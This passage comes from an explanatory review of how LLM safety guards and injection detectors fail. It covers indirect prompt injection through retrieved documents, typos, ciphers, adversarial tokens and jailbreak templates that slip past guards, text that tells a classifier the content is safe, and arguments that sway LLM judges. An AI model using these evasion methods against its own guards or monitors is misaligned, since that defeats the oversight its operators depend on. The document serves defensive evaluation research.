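| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% |

When the five instructions were worded like contract clauses, Prompt Guard 2, Wolf Defender and ProtectAI v1 detected none of them, even in isolation, and PIGuard detected one. Removing the surrounding text can help only if the guard detects the instruction on its own.

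### More reasoning and better instructions

As a first remedy, She et al. had the gpt-oss models reason for longer. Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. The input flip rate started at only about 3%, so the cut removed about a sixth of those flips. The share of flips that were negative also fell, but they were still the majority, and the guard still missed more harmful queries with documents than without. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases, so the team left it out of the results. Longer reasoning also makes every request slower and more expensive, for a modest gain.

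They also rewrote the guards' instructions to warn that the input might contain retrieved documents and to tell the guard to ignore them. This reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. However, it raised the negative share for four of the five input guards, and that can cancel the benefit. Suppose documents flip 10% of a guard's verdicts on harmful queries, with 70% of the flips negative:

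rise in miss rate = 10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 4.0 points

If new instructions cut the flip rate to 8% but raise the negative share to 80%, the result is worse:

rise in miss rate = 8 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 4.8 points

Better wording might reduce flips more than this first attempt did. But even a guard that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore the documents would also ignore any attack hidden in them.

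### Screening the query and the documents separately

The obvious fix for an input guard is to give it only the user's query, so that retrieved documents can't flip its verdict. An output guard can judge the response alongside the query, also without the documents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already offers this option in its hosted guard service. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that applications with retrieval may need to check only the user's input, not the search results. The check can also run before retrieval begins, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*.

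The drawback is that nothing screens the documents. In the AWS service, developers tag the text they want checked, and the guard skips the rest. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* presents this as a way to include material that the developer considers safe. A pharmacy's own leaflets might qualify, but a document library that also holds customer reviews or web pages would not, because it is open to indirect prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it.

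So the query and the retrieved documents need separate checks. An input guard can check the query for harmful intent, while an injection detector checks each document for hidden instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend filters at the input, retrieval and output stages, although they tested only the main models' own safety training. Researchers who study AI agents already screen incoming text by itself. In *RAISED* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 checks every new tool response independently, and a short notice replaces any response it flags. PromptArmor, one of the defences in *MetaPI* (2026), examines each tool output without the user's task and deletes only the passage its guard identifies as an injection.

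Separate screening has practical advantages too. If the detector flags one leaflet out of five, the system can drop it and answer from the other four, so a false alarm on a document does much less harm than one on a query. The operator can also screen each document when it enters the library and repeat the check only when the document or the detector changes.

A direct test would run the same queries and documents through one guard that reads the combined prompt and through separate guards, then compare misses and false alarms. None of these studies did this, but three 2026 experiments tested parts of the idea.

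Chen and colleagues split long inputs into chunks, ran the guard on each and labelled the whole input unsafe if the guard flagged any chunk. This stops distant text from diluting the harmful part, though it doesn't distinguish a query from a document. For inputs of 1,000 words, about the length of a retrieval prompt, chunks of 128 words raised the average F1 score of six guards from 73.8 to 79.9. The gains were much larger for longer inputs, and they also appeared when the filler was chat logs, code or Chinese text. For inputs of 250 words, chunking made the guards slightly worse.

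Those results probably understate the false alarms. In the main experiment, a panel of guards had already cleared the Wikipedia filler, so its chunks were unlikely to trigger a false alarm. Ordinary documents aren't screened this way, and each extra chunk is another chance for a mistake. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) of harmless 20-chunk documents.

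In the contract experiment, Heimann and colleagues also flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold, in most cases with chunks of 512 tokens. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 61% of 683 ordinary commercial contracts and 43% of another 510 from a public collection. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) flagged 1% or fewer, but it detected few of the planted instructions. Smaller chunks might not stop coherent text from suppressing ProtectAI-v2's score. The 600 characters that did so in Biswas's experiment are roughly 100 words, which would fit inside one of Chen and colleagues' 128-word chunks.

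General models did far better as document screeners. Heimann and colleagues prompted two of Anthropic's models to judge whom an instruction was aimed at and what effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts in either collection, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% in one and 5.0% in the other. When Haiku screened everything and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged, the system caught 90% of the planted instructions that tried to direct the review, with no false alarms on the company's contracts. This cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus throughout. The results cover one type of document and a limited set of attacks, but they suggest that small detectors' poor performance isn't inherent in screening documents by themselves.

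Ahmed and colleagues tested a complete system that treats the user's text and retrieved documents differently. A classifier and a set of rules screen the user's input, a second layer stops retrieved text from overriding the operator's instructions, and a third checks the response. Across three main models, the system cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The best single layer left about 39% of attacks successful. The second layer handles documents according to their source and doesn't classify them, so the experiment supports layered defences but doesn't show how much a document guard would add.

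Separate screening can also miss text that is harmful only in context, and better detectors won't fix this. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard that processes each prompt independently, reports that many of its misses on one benchmark were short conversational replies that annotators had labelled unsafe after reading the whole exchange. A query that refers to "the second method" in a document could cause the same problem, because the query and the document might each look harmless on their own. An output guard is more likely to catch such a case, since the main model's answer has to include the details that the query left out.

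## Rewording, disguise and instructions aimed at the guard

Retrieved documents can change a guard's verdict even when the text it judges stays the same. Changing the text itself can also change the verdict. Some changes are innocent, since a main model may phrase the same refusal in several ways and a user may mistype a word. People also make hostile changes, such as disguising a request so that the guard won't recognise it or writing instructions to the guard itself.

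### The same meaning in other words

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how paraphrasing a response affects guards. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. The same model paraphrased each response and discarded the paraphrases it judged to differ in meaning.

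In one example from Liu and colleagues, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.02 probability of harm and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.59. At a threshold of 0.5, it therefore labelled the second refusal unsafe. That refusal contains the word "unsafe", which they found could move a guard's score by itself.

Pinneri and Louizos counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got a different verdict. They reported the flip rate separately for responses that the guard had originally scored as clearly unsafe (0.75 or above), uncertain, or clearly safe (0.25 or below). The last two columns show the average flip rate across the three groups before and after the training described below.

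| Guard | Clearly unsafe | Uncertain | Clearly safe | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
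| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

Flips among uncertain responses are unsurprising, since their scores start near the threshold. The first column is more worrying, because guards often passed at least one paraphrase of a response they had confidently labelled unsafe. Responses they had confidently labelled safe almost never flipped.

These rates aren't comparable with the 10.9% for retrieved documents, because each response had several chances to flip, one for every paraphrase. The round figures of 50%, 75% and 60% also suggest that the clearly unsafe group was small. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so some flips may have corrected false alarms.

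Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The main text gives the filter's precision as over 90%, but the appendix gives 64% at the threshold used. That means human raters had given similarity scores below 4 out of 5 to more than a third of the pairs the filter accepted from a standard set of sentence pairs. A stricter setting reached 92% precision but kept only 6.5% of the true paraphrases.

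To make guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned them on the paraphrase sets without any human labels. For a set of n versions with scores p₁ to pₙ, training minimises the average distance from a shared target p̂:

L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Suppose five versions of a response get harm scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10, so three look harmful and two look safe. Using the mean, 0.63, as the target would pull the three high scores down. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are skewed. When a few versions look much safer than the rest, as here, the target is the 75th percentile, or 0.88. When a few look much more harmful, it is the 25th percentile, and for a roughly symmetric set it is the 60th. The loss in this example is (0.02 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.48 + 0.78) / 5, or 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from the two versions that look safe.

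This training cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of labelled responses, rose by one to three points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth. Training towards the mean often produced even fewer flips, but accuracy fell because the guards shifted towards labelling everything safe, and some no longer gave any response a clearly unsafe score.

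The skew-aware rule avoids that drift, but it still relies on the guard's majority verdict. If a guard misses most versions of a harmful response, training teaches it to miss the rest too. ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell by almost half, but its accuracy on BeaverTails only rose from 47.7% to 49.1%, about chance for a safe-or-unsafe question.

The results were more mixed on four styles that were not used in the guards' training, including legalese and pirate talk. After the training, verdicts on clearly unsafe responses flipped less often for all six guards. But verdicts on clearly safe responses flipped more often for three of them, and for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Those flips turn "safe" into "unsafe", so the training may have reduced misses but increased false alarms on unusual prose.

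The wording of the guard's own instructions can also matter. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to moderate content by choosing between two lettered options, to flag it or to leave it. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%.

Hu then changed the prompt for four models on three benchmarks. Rewording the policy kept the direction of error in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the two answer letters reversed it in four, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. Part of what looks like caution or permissiveness in those two models is therefore a preference for one letter. The test is coarse, since error rates could change substantially without changing direction. Guards with a fixed output format avoid the lettering problem, but anyone who writes a classification prompt for a general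 model should test it with the letters assigned both ways.

### Arguing with a judge

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested what happens when someone gives a model a reason to change its verdict, which a paraphrase does not do. The team asked nine general models, none newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.6 Opus, to judge items from six datasets covering safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text. Each model first gave a verdict without pressure, and the team then tried to change it.

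Repeating the question, adding a random string to the instructions or reordering two opposing arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers then challenged the judge with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or an invented consensus of reviewers. They tried each challenge once and then over ten turns. In the hardest test, another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

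A single challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts on average, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A model's consistency when asked the same question again poorly predicted its consistency under argument. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts of the nine models when the team repeated the question (2%), but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. The results below are averages across the nine models for safe-or-unsafe verdicts on the three safety datasets, after up to ten turns.

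| Dataset | Mild doubt | Invented consensus | Adaptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 28.0% | 29.0% | 69.7% |
| Aegis | 33.4% | 30.7% | 78.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 19.4% | 44.0% | 73.8% |

The figures for the adaptive persuader seem to count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it. Across all the datasets, a persuader had changed about 55% of two-way verdicts by the tenth turn, still more than any scripted challenge did.

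Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the judge's changed verdicts moved away from the dataset's label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. At 60%, every 100 changes introduce 60 errors and correct 40, a net increase of 20.

This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it may seem. If a judge is right on 60% of items and then flips binary verdicts at random, 60% of the flips will make a correct verdict wrong. The team picked difficult items, so a starting accuracy near 60% is plausible. The safest reading is that the arguments contained little useful information and the judges changed their verdicts anyway.

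Choosing difficult items also raised some of the rates. On an unfiltered WildGuard sample, scripted pressure changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, although the adaptive persuader was just as successful (70.3%). The team did not try the same arguments on human moderators, so nobody knows whether they would hold out longer.

Most guards give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the 2% to 9% result is the relevant one for them. The other results apply to systems that let people appeal a moderation decision to a model, or that let an AI agent reply to the model supervising it. *Jagged Judges* also found that the verdicts most likely to change were those on which the nine models had initially disagreed, so disagreement can serve as a warning sign that is easy to check.

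### Typos, codes and adversarial strings

Bassani and Sanchez (2025) provide the broadest comparison of guards on deliberately disguised requests, in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 13 guards, plus a general Mistral model under two different prompts, on 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Most of these 15 setups missed few of the harmful requests in plain English. They then altered the requests with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers, or euphemism and metaphor, or embedded them in known jailbreaks.

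The table gives miss rates for five of the guards. For typos, disguised keywords and jailbreak templates, a request counts as missed if any variant of that kind got past the guard. MD-Judge is an academic guard built on Mistral.

| Guard | Plain | Typos | Disguised keywords | Veiled expressions | 84 jailbreak templates | One adversarial token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 1% | 13% |
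| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 100% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 100% | 97% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 0% | 78% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 100% | 61% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 100 requests. A miss rate of 20% has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. But the larger drops in detection are far outside that margin. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, went from missing 1 request in 100 to missing 20 when the only change was misspelling.

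The last column covers a token that an automated search chose to mislead each guard. One such token produced an average miss rate of 44.5% across the 15 systems, and four produced miss rates of 81% to 100%. Attackers can tailor strings this way because the weights of these guards are public.

An attacker can get past a guard that catches most jailbreak attempts by trying many templates. Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10% of requests per template, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one of the 84 templates. If each template had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried all 84 would fail on about one request in 7,000.

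IBM's Granite Guardian models look far better than the others, but they also flag many harmless requests. With one kind of keyword disguise, the four Granite models flagged 92% to 99% of harmless requests, compared with 21% for Llama Guard 3 8B. They had apparently learned to treat strange-looking text as unsafe whatever it meant. These false alarms may be tolerable for deliberate disguises, which few innocent users would need, but they are harder to accept for typos. One kind of typo led Granite Guardian 3.1 8B to flag 27% of harmless requests and Granite Guardian 3 2B to flag 62%.

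Ciphers show this effect most clearly. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B labelled every request safe under one encoding and every request unsafe under another, whether or not the request was harmful. The verdict depended entirely on the encoding, so an operator could not use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The Granite models' 3% to 9% miss rates on veiled expressions are more promising, because euphemisms look like ordinary English. However, Bassani and Sanchez had no harmless veiled requests for comparison, so they couldn't check for false alarms on this kind of wording.

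A request that the guard misses doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer, because the main model may still refuse it or fail to interpret it correctly through the disguise. Bassani and Sanchez tested the guards on their own, so their miss rates overstate how often an attack on a complete system would succeed.

### Text addressed to the classifier

Many guards are language models that can follow instructions, and some attacks exploit this. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and told the classifier, in added text, that the content was safe. Biswas used a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge and scored the same inputs with two encoder classifiers for comparison.

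| Detector | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.708 | 0.809 | 31 | 10 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.557 | 0.043 | 0 | 108 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.681 | 0.186 | 0 | 104 |

The same text made the judge worse and the encoders much better, a pattern that Biswas calls a double dissociation. The judge sometimes followed the instruction, whereas the encoders don't follow instructions and detected more attacks because the extra text, full of commands, resembled one.

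The encoders' gain came from reacting to words that often appear in injections, which also makes them flag harmless text. When Biswas gave the detectors harmless prompts containing such words, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of them and Prompt Guard 2 (86M) flagged 19%, compared with 3% for the judge.

Running both kinds of detector would remove the benefit of this trick. If the system blocks an input when either detector flags it, the combined miss rate can't exceed the lower of their individual miss rates, which is 4.3% for the judge paired with Prompt Guard 2. But an attacker would then leave out the extra text, and the combined rate could be as high as 55.7%. The system would also raise both detectors' false alarms. In a separate test, Biswas found that automated rewording raised both encoders' miss rates but also made the attacks succeed much less often against the main model.

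Attackers can also try to cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied guards that screen images together with text. They altered harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice and paired them with ordinary requests that the attacker didn't control. The altered pictures made four guards block those requests 78% to 84% of the time.

The attack stops the service from working for people who happen to use the pictures, though it lets nothing harmful through. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off. The attack requires access to the guard's weights, so it threatens open guards more directly than private ones. A text version would be a particular problem for a system that shows its guard the retrieved documents, because one document that reliably triggered false alarms could block every query that retrieved it.

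### Constitutional Classifiers

Most of these results concern small, open guards that cover many kinds of harm. Companies that run large models can train guards for a narrower job and pay people to attack them before release. Anthropic did this with the system introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get a model to answer most of the harmful questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only once is less dangerous, because making a weapon takes answers to many questions.

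The training starts from a constitution, a written description of what the classifiers should allow and block. Language models use it to generate synthetic training examples, so developers can cover a new threat by changing the constitution and generating more examples. In the versions below, the constitution concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first Constitutional Classifiers system had one classifier for the prompt and another that judged the response without seeing the prompt. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in it. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it.

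Both kinds of attack also made the main model less capable. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The team fixed this by judging the response together with the prompt, using what it calls an exchange classifier. A coded answer may look harmless on its own, but it is easier to recognize when read with the prompt that set up the code. The classifier checks the response repeatedly while the main model is writing it. To save money, the team later added a cheaper classifier that reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the more accurate one.

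Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
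| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half the older design's, but it is based on two jailbreaks. The 95% intervals are about 1 to 32 per million for the exchange classifier and about 10 to 32 for the older design, so chance could explain the difference. The two systems also guarded different main models. The mechanism is better evidence than the counts that the newer design is stronger.

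The final version adds linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to values the main model has already computed, so they need almost no extra compute. In a trial on real traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million, compared with 3,800 per million at the first system's refusal rate. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

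These results are much better than any open guard has produced, and they make it hard to argue that guards are inherently easy to fool. But false alarms are easier to avoid with a classifier that covers only weapons than with one that also covers insults, fraud and medical advice, because very few ordinary conversations come near the subject of weapons.

### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

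A benchmark of attacks can prove that a guard is weak, but it can't prove that a guard is strong. An attacker is free to choose the method that works best, so the miss rate that matters is the highest one over all possible attacks:

worst-case miss rate = maximum over all attacks ≥ maximum over the attacks tested

Testing more attacks can raise the highest miss rate found but never lower it. If a guard catches 95% of requests under the worst attack in a benchmark, its robustness against a determined attacker is at most 95%. For this reason, Bassani and Sanchez say that their harmful prompts have only "negative predictive power".

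Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every harmful request in a well-known jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction, but it missed 98% after researchers reworded the jailbreak and kept its logic. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%, and ShieldGemma 9B's from 33% to 80%. The Granite model had probably learned the published wording, or something close to it, rather than the method. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that ten guards did worse on novel attacks than on public benchmarks.

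Red-teaming is a harder test because people adapt to what they learn about the guard, but it too gives only an upper bound on the guard's robustness. No participant in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Since no test can rule out every attack, it is more useful to measure how much work a successful one takes. Four jailbreaks got Anthropic's older system to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours of work each. The only one that succeeded against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A single case is weak evidence, but a defender can try to increase both the hours of work an attack takes and the capability lost in the process. By that standard, a guard that fails after one misspelling is much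 weaker than one that takes an expert several weeks to break, even though both have a worst-case miss rate close to 100%.

### When a verdict should change

A guard should use some of the context around the text it judges. Harmless encyclopedia passages make guards miss harmful queries, which is a reason to remove context, but Anthropic's classifiers became harder to fool once they could read the response together with its prompt.

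The two findings are compatible if a verdict is meant to depend on the harm the content could do under the policy. Context that changes the likely harm is then a good reason to change the verdict. A prompt that supplies the key to a coded response changes the likely harm, but five passages about the general history of a subject usually don't. A made-up claim that other reviewers disagree gives no information about the content either. But a counterargument may reveal something the judge overlooked, and a judge that never accepted one would be useless for appeals.

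Ordinary users rarely address the guard, so text that tells it to call an input safe is, if anything, a reason for suspicion. The encoders in Biswas's test therefore moved in the right direction, toward "unsafe", although they were reacting to the vocabulary.

Earlier turns of a conversation can also make an innocent request dangerous. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 such conversations about everyday tasks, with photographs. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks for help making a cold tomato dish on the same board, without saying that they have washed it. The last request is harmless by itself, but a good answer would mention cleaning the board first.

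The 16 main models handled between 2.9% and 92.7% of the cases safely. Claude Opus 5.5, which also graded the answers, scored highest, but only 0.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Sol. Removing the photographs made all 16 models less safe, by up to 41 points, because they often held the evidence of danger. Deng and colleagues did not test guards, but a guard that reads only the latest message would lack the same evidence.

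Consistency training could make this problem worse if its paraphrases differ in meaning. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.79 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.10. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so it is reasonable for the scores to differ. After training, the scores were 0.88 and 0.56, and the guard labelled both sentences unsafe. Training removed the flip, but perhaps only because the guard no longer detected a real difference in meaning.

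A flip rate can't detect that kind of failure, because it counts every change as a fault. A fairer test would include pairs where the added text doesn't change the harm and pairs where it does. A guard that ignored all context would score perfectly on the first kind and get one verdict wrong in every pair of the second kind. None of these studies tested the same guard on both kinds.

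## Why benchmark scores overstate performance on unseen attacks

Benchmarks usually draw their test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. A guard can then score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without learning what makes a prompt harmful. A guard that does this won't score as well on prompts from other sources.

### Learning the source instead of the harm

Suppose a developer has a dataset of 1,000 harmful commands and another of 1,000 harmless questions, trains a guard on 80% of each, and tests it on the rest. A guard that flags everything without a question mark would classify every test prompt correctly and get an AUROC of 1. At the pharmacy, it would block a customer who types "List the side effects of ibuprofen" and let through any harmful request that ends in a question mark.

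The test can't reveal the mistake, because the wrong rule and the right one give the same verdict on all 2,000 prompts. Adding more prompts from the same two datasets wouldn't help. The problem is worst when each dataset is wholly harmful or wholly harmless, because the guard model can then infer every label from the source. If a dataset is 60% harmless, recognising the source is enough to get only 60% of its labels right.

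In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models' internal activations to detect harmful prompts, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the same two datasets, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets, depending on the model and the training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, so doing well on them didn't require any understanding of harm.

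The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so a request to build a weapon might become a request to bake bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly, because they had mostly learned to detect the phrasing used in harmful datasets.

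### Leaving one dataset out

Holding back whole datasets fixes the test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a password and ordinary text such as office emails. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing guards are weak, but the data and code are public.

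The classifiers were linear probes, like those in the final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Fomin took the 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message and fitted one weight to each:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

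The h values are the activations, the w values are the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The usual test, cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together, trains the probe on four fifths of them and tests it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every prompt has been used for testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the probe on every dataset except one and tests it on that one. Fomin repeated this for each dataset, after merging two that used the same password task.

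The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. The chance that it ranked a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin found drops in AUROC of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models from three families, although all four scored above 0.99 under cross-validation.

The trick in the toy example would work well on this benchmark. Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. Based on Fomin's class counts, a classifier that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from and gave that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of prompts.

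The drop in accuracy varied widely across datasets. The third column below gives the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset included in training, and the fourth gives its accuracy when that dataset was excluded from training. The columns use different samples of prompts, so the gaps between them are approximate.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
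| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row may worry operators most. A probe trained without Enron emails flagged about one ordinary email in six, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when its training data included them.

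Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. On five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, leaving the dataset out of training still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. The 0.912 AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so mismatched scales could have lowered it. But a single probe scored all of BIPIA, a set of documents with hidden instructions, and its AUROC there was only 0.655, so the ranking itself was poor on at least some unseen data.

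A detector's performance on one unseen dataset is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. The same Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, though both are collections of direct harmful requests. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best injection detector differed between unseen datasets. Biswas found that detectors that caught most jailbreaks missed most of the hidden instructions that redirect a model.

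### Counting the shortcuts

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe relied on. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. A classifier using these features identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

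A shortcut, in Fomin's analysis, is a feature whose weight depends on having a particular dataset in the training data. If feature j has weight w_j after training on everything and w_j^(−i) after training without dataset i, its retention is the worst case over all datasets:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without the Enron emails and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0, or 0.03, so nearly all its apparent value came from Jayavibhav. Fomin found a real feature with that retention that fired more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simpler check would have passed it.

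Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Some of these features may be legitimate. Mosscap supplied nearly all the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that correctly responds to password extraction would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. Mosscap also accounted for more shortcuts than any other dataset, including six of the 14 on Llama. Retention can't show whether a feature responds to Mosscap's style or to an attack that only Mosscap contains.

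The shortcuts don't fully account for the gap either. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard fixes, including reweighting the datasets, deleting the shortcut features and training the classifier to be useless for identifying datasets, raised left-out accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The worst fix, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. This overlap would be expected if some attacks appear in only one dataset.

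Training on better-chosen examples has a similar limit. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained an injection detector that wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts from its own test set and 31% of harmless prompts from outside chat collections. The outside prompts all touched on subjects such as security or system prompts, so the 31% is not an estimate for everyday traffic. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts in the same style, but most of the false alarms on outside prompts remained.

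A more promising approach is to avoid training on the benchmarks at all. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions. One reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test data came from the same benchmark, but no detector trained on a different benchmark beat chance (0.47 to 0.52). AlignmentCheck, which prompts a general model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves the user's goal, reached 0.930 without training on either benchmark. Most of its alerts would still be false if only 2% of sessions were hijacked.

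### The probe against two released guards

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. For a fair comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-alarm rate on harmless datasets matched each guard's. The figures are the share of attacks caught.

| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, 0.4% false alarms | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
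| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
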